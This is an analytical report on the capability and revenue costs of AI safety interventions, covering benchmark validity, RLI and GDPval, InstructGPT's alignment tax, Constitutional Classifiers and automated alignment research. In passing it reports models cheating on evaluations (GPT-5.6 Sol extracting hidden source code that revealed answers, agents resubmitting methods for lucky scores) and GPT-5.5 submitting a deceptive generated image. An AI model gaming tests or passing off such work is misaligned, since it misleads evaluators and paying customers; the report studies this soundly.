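| Treated, messier code | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Treated, cleaner code | 58% | 55% | 32% |

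The first treated model produces a fifth less work of acceptable quality than the untreated model, even though its benchmark score did not fall. The second produces slightly more than the untreated model despite scoring two points lower on the benchmark.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be overly strict, because the developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. If an intervention leads a model to solve problems in a different but equally good way, such a test would record a loss of capability. METR found good work rejected on only one of the 27 issues in its sample, where maintainers approved a change that had failed the tests.

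Whether people accept a model's work depends on trust as well as quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had passed all automatic checks. For all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. An intervention that made models explain their work honestly might reduce this reluctance, though the survey didn't test that.

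Reviewers also accept changes that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 AI-written changes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Even when reviewers rejected such a change, they asked for a measurement only 3% of the time. Merge rates are a better proxy for value than test scores, but a customer can still spend some time paying for work that has no benefit.

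Repairing AI-generated work can cost more than the customer expects. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* describes a freelancer who spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck. Listings for such cleanup jobs on Freelancer.com rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, partly because many more people use AI, so the rise doesn't show that the average piece of AI work has become worse.

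### Scores inflated by cheating

An intervention can also lower a benchmark score by stopping the agent from cheating, just as it can lower the reward in training. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

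METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The last estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

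Suppose an intervention stopped the cheating, and the model then failed every task on which it used to cheat. If cheating had counted as success, the measured horizon would fall from over 270 hours to about 11, which looks like a delay of more than 18 months if horizons double every four months. If cheating had already counted as failure, the measured horizon would stay the same, or rise if the model now solved some of those tasks honestly.

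Code that passes because the agent found the answers is usually worthless to a customer. The standard method is therefore the best of the three for estimating a commercial loss, although it can understate what a model could do without cheating. METR also thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a developer should use identical wording for both arms.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

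Two benchmarks are meant to measure work that people would pay for. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals devised tasks typical of their own jobs. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that these projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two benchmarks' designs in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

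| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | Evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

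RLI scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better test conditions may explain part of the rise, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. In a paired comparison, the developer would have to keep all these conditions equal.

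Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with practical usefulness, but they note that both omit much of what a job involves. The agent gets one set of instructions and can't ask the client anything. It receives all the information it needs, without the irrelevant material found in a real office, and it doesn't have to follow a company's policies. RLI also excludes work that evaluators can't judge by looking or listening. An intervention that made an agent ask a useful question before starting would not improve its score on either benchmark, though a client might value the question. Neither benchmark measures what a client would pay for work that falls slightly short, or how much damage a confident mistake would do.

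A benchmark of 240 projects is too small to detect minor losses. At a success rate of 15.8%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point, a developer would need about 20,000 projects per arm if each arm had different projects. Using the same projects in both arms would reduce this number, but probably not to anything near 240.

Automatic grading would make large samples affordable, but the Center for AI Safety found that it distorts the results. It built an AI judge that inspects the work in the relevant software, and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge put the success rate at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, two to three times the rates human evaluators found. It put Opus 4.8 only 5% ahead of GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators had put it a third ahead, though that difference is also uncertain because it comes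 from just five projects. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a developer can't use its scores to measure the size of a loss.

In one of the projects, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A careless judge would prefer the deceptive picture to an honest picture of the 3D model, so honesty training could lower the score.

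Remote Labor Index (RLI) results also limit the use of time horizons. METR's time horizons rely on success rates falling as software tasks take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such fall across RLI projects. A delay calculated from a shorter horizon on coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on sales to designers or architects.

### More code without equally more value

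Evidence from companies and software markets shows that output can grow much faster than its value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double the number of pull requests (PRs) merged per engineer with AI. In a sample of 196,212 PRs by 802 developers, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The main estimate of AI's effect, which accounts for changes that affected the whole company, was a 1.46-fold increase.

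Each reviewer also handled about twice as many changes, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes later undone did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. He et al. also found that changes had become larger and that more of them were new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't merely splitting their work into smaller pieces. But they say these findings don't show the value of the added code.

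Their spending figures are just as relevant to an AI developer. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. The company had set no limits on token use, so this may be an extreme case, but it shows that revenue can change very differently from the customer's output. An intervention that made a model write more tokens per task might even raise revenue until customers compared their bills.

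Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Once developers were using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, they made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes), but worked on 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases. The study also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally increased but their total use in the first three months after launch had not, possibly because the additional apps were poor or because users need more time to find them. It doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the pattern may be different.

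Demirer and colleagues attribute the declining gains to human bottlenecks such as code review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is

Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³)/2]^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, X is what the AI produces, and H is the effective work of the people who check and release it. If X and H both start at 1 and H stays at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and no increase in X can raise Y by more than 26%.

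Suppose a customer is at X = 2 and H = 1, and an intervention makes the AI produce 10% less. Finished output falls by only 1.3%. If the intervention instead makes the AI's work harder to check, so that reviewers get 10% less done, finished output falls by 9%. If it makes the work easier to check and reviewers get 10% more done, finished output rises by 9%. Under these assumptions, an agent that is slightly slower but reports its mistakes clearly could be worth more than the baseline. If AI takes over more of the reviewing, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, human effort will limit output less and lost AI output will matter more.

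### When two points cost most of the sales

Small losses can also have a much larger effect on sales than on scores. Suppose that a customer pays a person $15 to process a claim, and an agent does it for $5. A failure that nobody notices costs $200. If the agent fails with probability f and nobody checks its work, the customer gains

$10 − $200f

per claim. This is zero at a failure rate of 5%, so the customer needs an agent that succeeds at least 95% of the time. A model with a 96% success rate saves $2 per claim, while one with a 94% success rate loses $2. The first is worth buying and the second isn't.

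A 200-task test could not reliably distinguish the two models. They would get about 192 and 188 tasks right, a gap of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer would need to test each model on roughly 1,860 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Customers require different success rates, so the effect on sales depends on how many have requirements between the two rates. The table assumes that customers buy if the model meets their requirements, and that those requirements are evenly spread over the range shown.

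| Success rate that customers require | Buy at 96% | Buy at 94% | Customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 93% to 97% | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% to 100% | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 50% to 100% | 92% | 88% | 4% |
| 60% to 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Cheap checking removes most of this sensitivity. If the customer in the first example can check each claim for $3, catch every failure and have a person redo it for $15, the gain per claim is $7 − $15f, where f is the failure rate. The gain is $6.40 with the better model and $6.10 with the worse one. Both models are then worth buying, and the customer would pay only 30 cents more per claim for the better one. A developer should therefore expect thresholds mainly where customers let agents act unsupervised and mistakes are expensive. Small per-step losses that compound over long tasks can push an agent below such a threshold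 even when its scores on short tests have hardly changed.

### From a capability index to revenue

Forecasters sometimes skip these steps and relate capability directly to revenue. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the relation at ten times the revenue for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks. If this applied to a single model, a deficit of d points would multiply its revenue by

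10^(−d/15)

One point would then cost about 14% of revenue, and three points about 37%.

A trend over time is not enough to infer these revenue losses. While models improved, businesses also learned how to use them, and AI companies built data centres and hired sales staff. Some of this would have increased revenue even if the models had stayed the same. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, a one-point benchmark loss would reduce revenue by about 7% instead of 14%.

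A second problem is that the leading developers improved at about the same time, so their combined revenue over the years is little evidence of what happens when one falls behind the others. Suppose that two developers charge the same price and start with half of the market each. One adopts an intervention that lowers its model's benchmark score by d points, which multiplies the odds that a customer chooses it by e^(−kd), where k measures how readily customers switch. The industry's revenue trend is compatible with both k = 0.1 and k = 1. A one-point deficit would reduce the developer's market share from 50% to 47.5% if k = 0.1, a 5% loss of revenue, and to 27% if k = 1, a 46% loss.

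How readily customers switch depends on the product. Leike's warning about easy switching, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, applies most to models sold through an API, which lets customers' software call the model. Customers who have trained their staff and built their review process around one agent may tolerate a larger capability deficit. A developer that is short of chips and already turning customers away may lose no revenue for a while.

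A developer could directly measure how a post-training intervention affects revenue. It could train a current model with and without the intervention, then randomly assign each customer to one version, at the same price, for several months. Comparing how many customers leave each version would account for switching to rivals, which benchmarks can't measure. The developer should also record tokens per completed task to avoid mistaking longer answers for higher demand. The experiment would need many customers to detect a small effect, and its result would apply only to the rivals and prices of that period.

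## How the cost of a technique changes after adoption

Paired runs measure an intervention's capability cost when a developer first tries it, but engineers keep improving the technique for years after adoption. A developer might accept an initial estimate of 20% if the cost can be brought down with experience, but look for another technique if it will stay at 20%. The few cases with figures from before and after these improvements show large declines in cost, though some techniques have less room to improve than others.

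### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 with RL on human preferences (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The RL made the model worse at several unrelated tests. The team then mixed pretraining updates into the RL, so that the model also kept training on ordinary text from GPT-3's training data.

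The table gives scores for models with 175 billion parameters and worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RL | After RL with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing recovered all the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on the other two tests, and human raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without mixing. Mixing doubled the RL training time, but the RL run with mixing used only 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so mixing probably added about 0.8% of the pretraining compute.

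The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2. A model trained only to imitate human-written answers, the stage before RL, scored 15.8, so most of the loss probably came from that stage.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found an even simpler remedy, which is to average the model's parameters from before and after the preference training:

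averaged parameters = (1 − α) × before + α × after

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1 by testing several values, with no further training. On a model with 3 billion parameters, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalising large changes to the parameters. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when replay used four times as much pretraining text as preference data. OpenAI had used eight pretraining examples per RL episode, so this comparison doesn't settle whether averaging or replay is better.

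The size of the reduction depends on α. Averaging also lowers the reward, so some of the recovered capability comes from aligning the model less. A developer therefore has to compare remedies at the same safety target, as with any other capability cost.

Other changes made the feedback cheaper. OpenAI had hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, trained a reward model to predict their rankings, and run RL against that model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model (*InstructionCP*, 2024). Developers can also have an AI system choose between the answers. If a person takes two minutes per comparison at $30 an hour, a million comparisons cost $1 million. An AI judge that reads 2,000 tokens per comparison, at $3 per million tokens, would make the same number of comparisons for $6,000.

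These prices are illustrative, and the saving is in labels. The possible saving in compute was small, since InstructGPT's entire RL run used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Cheaper feedback also doesn't restore lost benchmark points. Lin and colleagues found that a variant of averaging also helped models trained with DPO, which suggests that some of the benchmark loss remains with DPO.

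Preference training is now routine in post-training, and frontier developers combine it with RL on problems whose answers a program can check. Lin and colleagues reported that nearly all the latest open models on a public leaderboard used either DPO or fine-tuning on the best of several sampled answers. Frontier developers rarely publish their full recipes, so outsiders can't tell which remedies they use or how much of the capability loss remains.

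### A safeguard that became about 28 times cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a more recent comparison, are separate models that read conversations and block harmful content, following a written list of what is allowed. Because they safeguard a deployed model rather than change how it is trained, their drawbacks are extra inference compute and needless refusals.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless queries and used a lot of compute. An improved version added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The full paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that the team saved compute by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the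 23.7% was already lower than the prototype's overhead.

About a year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the added compute at roughly 1% and refusals of harmless queries at 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the costs of each step in the redesign.

| System | Compute, relative to the old system | Share of live queries refused |
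|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first change fixed weaknesses the team had found in the old system, which increased the safeguard's compute use. The next change cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline reduced it by a factor of three, and sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier accounted for the rest.

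The last saving came from a probe that uses almost no compute. The probe is a simple calculation on activations the protected model has already produced. In the previous design, the small classifier read all traffic, using a third as much compute per query as the larger one, and the larger one read 10% of traffic. The total was 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. With the probe, only 5.5% of traffic reached the larger classifier, which cut compute to about an eighth of the previous design's.

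The two sets of compute figures agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement because the 0.38% was a statistically uncertain increase in a small sample. In the table, which is closer to a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final step raised them slightly.

### Four ways for a cost to fall

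These declines had different causes, and a small pilot can reveal only some of them in advance.

| Cause | Example | Can a small pilot reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better tuning | Choosing how much pretraining text to mix in | Yes, if the developer tries several settings |
| Reuse of data and code | OpenAI's pipeline shrinking from nine months to three | No, but the developer can list what it would reuse |
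| Redesign of the rest of the system | A probe that uses existing activations | Rarely, because a pilot keeps the rest fixed |
| Cheaper inputs | AI judges, smaller or newer classifier models | No, but the developer can estimate future prices |

InstructGPT shows that a small pilot can be useful for tuning a technique. In OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, mixing in pretraining updates recovered 95% of the performance lost on SQuADv2, 60% on DROP and 62% on translation. The same mixing strength also worked at 175 billion parameters, where the shares recovered were somewhat higher (101%, 74% and 76%). A pilot on the small model would have predicted the original drop less accurately, since SQuADv2 performance fell by 10.8 points in the small model and 17.8 in the large one.

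A pilot can also show that an obvious remedy will fail. Ouyang and colleagues tried a standard way to limit the side effects of RL, which is to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the original model. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward.

Reusing a technique mainly lowers the development and time taxes by spreading one-off development costs over more runs. It lowers the capability cost only indirectly, by leaving more of a fixed budget for training.

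Redesign is the hardest to foresee because a paired experiment keeps the rest of the recipe fixed, whereas engineers who have adopted a technique can change everything else to suit it. A filter might work better with a different mixture of text, and an agent that learns from approved steps might need a different way of exploring. The developer could run a second pilot in which engineers may change anything except the intervention, but the engineers would have to put the same effort into improving the untreated recipe, with the same freedom to change it.

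### Automated research as a source of faster decline

Tuning and redesign take researchers' time, and AI systems may be able to do some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and power seeking.

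Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a method and wrote a training program. After a monitor approved the code, the program trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

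For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained baseline on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The team ran selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement carried over. The team also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents outscored the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

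An agent used about $4 of inference per hour, while a researcher was paid $150 per hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in inference, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. These figures exclude GPU time and the work of building good benchmarks.

The study gives less evidence about capability cost. The team rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's result. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that scores about 60% has an interval of three points either way, so a method that lowered the score by three points could pass. If doubling the compute would add four points, that loss is a compute penalty of about 41%. The tests also would not detect damage to abilities outside mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. To lower the capability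 cost, a developer could instead fix the safety target and have the agents minimise the capability loss.

In an early test closer to the frontier, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, while published recipes for open models used 300,000 or more preference comparisons. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit used for the final score.

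Agents may also learn to make a technique's capability loss look smaller than it is. The team detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. None of the methods the team reported involved cheating. If agents were minimising measured capability loss, lucky scores would make the estimate too low.

The approach needs a fast, trustworthy score, so scheming is a hard case. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of agentic work, and they did not test whether their improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of tasks that people can't easily check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent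 is trying to sabotage the work. A developer might believe that a method prevented scheming with little loss of capability when it did not work.

### Why the record may be too optimistic

Techniques whose penalty stays high tend to fall out of use before anyone measures them again. Ouyang and colleagues note that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. Suppose ten techniques each start with a 20% penalty. Three fall to 5% and stay in use, while the other seven stay at 20% and developers abandon them. The penalty fell fourfold for the three still in use, but the average across all ten fell only to 15.5%. InstructGPT and the classifiers are also techniques that stayed in use.

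Baselines also improve, so beating an old one is weak evidence that the penalty has shrunk. For a 20% penalty to fall to 5%, the treated recipe's efficiency has to improve about 19% more than the ordinary recipe's (0.95/0.80 = 1.19). If both improve by the same percentage, the penalty stays at 20%.

The baseline also gets harder to measure after adoption, because engineers adjust the learning rates, data mixture and reward rules to suit the technique and stop tuning the recipe without it. If the developer later removes the technique from the current recipe to measure its capability cost, the resulting model will do worse than it would have if that recipe had received years of its own tuning. This will make the cost appear to have fallen further than it has. A fall in cost due to larger models can also be mistaken for the effect of experience with the technique, since training on human feedback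 reduced capability in Anthropic's small models but not in its large ones.

Some techniques become more costly after adoption. A technique may stop working on more capable models, as Leike expected of the methods behind InstructGPT. The classifiers became 50% more expensive before they became cheaper. OpenAI's latest models are harder to monitor through their reasoning, so it costs more to keep that reasoning useful to a monitor.

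Other capability losses may not shrink because they are part of how the technique works. A better classifier can stop a filter from removing harmless text, but the model still won't learn facts that appear only in the text the filter is meant to remove. Step-by-step approval has a similar limit unless the overseer improves.

Young's geometric theory makes a similar distinction. It implies a frontier, which is the most safety obtainable at each level of capability for a given amount of change to the model. Better tuning can bring a method closer to the frontier but not past it. On this account, simple parameter averaging falls somewhat short of the frontier, and using different averaging ratios for different layers gets closer, which would explain why Lin and colleagues could improve on simple averaging.

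### Putting decline into a forecast

Suppose a developer's first estimate is a 20% penalty. If the penalty halves with each generation of models, it will be 5% after two generations. If experience doesn't help, it will still be 20%. With effective compute tripling every year, a 5% penalty is a delay of 17 days, and a 20% penalty is a delay of 2.4 months.

An intermediate forecast assumes that part of the penalty is unavoidable. If *f* is the unavoidable part and the rest halves each generation, the penalty after *n* generations is

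f + (20% − f) × (1/2)ⁿ

The table applies the three forecasts to runs costing $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion.

| Forecast | First run | Second run | Third run | Value of compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each generation | 20% | 10% | 5% | $0.95 billion |
| Halves towards a floor of 8% | 20% | 14% | 11% | $1.61 billion |
| Does not fall | 20% | 20% | 20% | $2.60 billion |

Most of the difference comes from the later runs because they are much larger. For the first run, the developer should plan on 20% in every case.

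No source establishes halving per generation as a general rate. InstructGPT's loss on translation fell by three-quarters within a single research project, and the classifiers' compute fell about 28-fold in roughly a year. Both look like rapid early improvement to a new technique, which may not continue. If the developer tuned the treated arm carefully in its pilot, the 20% estimate already includes some of that improvement, and forecasting the same decline would count it twice.

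A forecast that the capability penalty will shrink after adoption is more reasonable when the pilot was rough, when the penalty varied a lot between settings, or when a control experiment suggests that the penalty comes from something incidental to the technique, as one did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The flat forecast is better when careful tuning has already stopped helping, or when the losses are mostly in tasks that need what the intervention removes. If filtering out discussion of AI mainly weakens a model's ability to design AI experiments, there is little reason to expect that loss to halve. The filter's effect on unrelated subjects might still shrink, so the developer could forecast the two losses separately.

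The forecast also has to account for growth in scale. If larger runs alone would raise the penalty from 20% to 30% over two generations, and experience halves it twice, the final penalty is 7.5%, compared with 5% if scale had no effect.

The developer can check the forecast by repeating its small paired runs with each new generation's recipe, giving both arms the same tuning budget. If the penalty is still 18% after one generation and the halving forecast predicted 10%, the developer should plan the next run on something close to the flat forecast.
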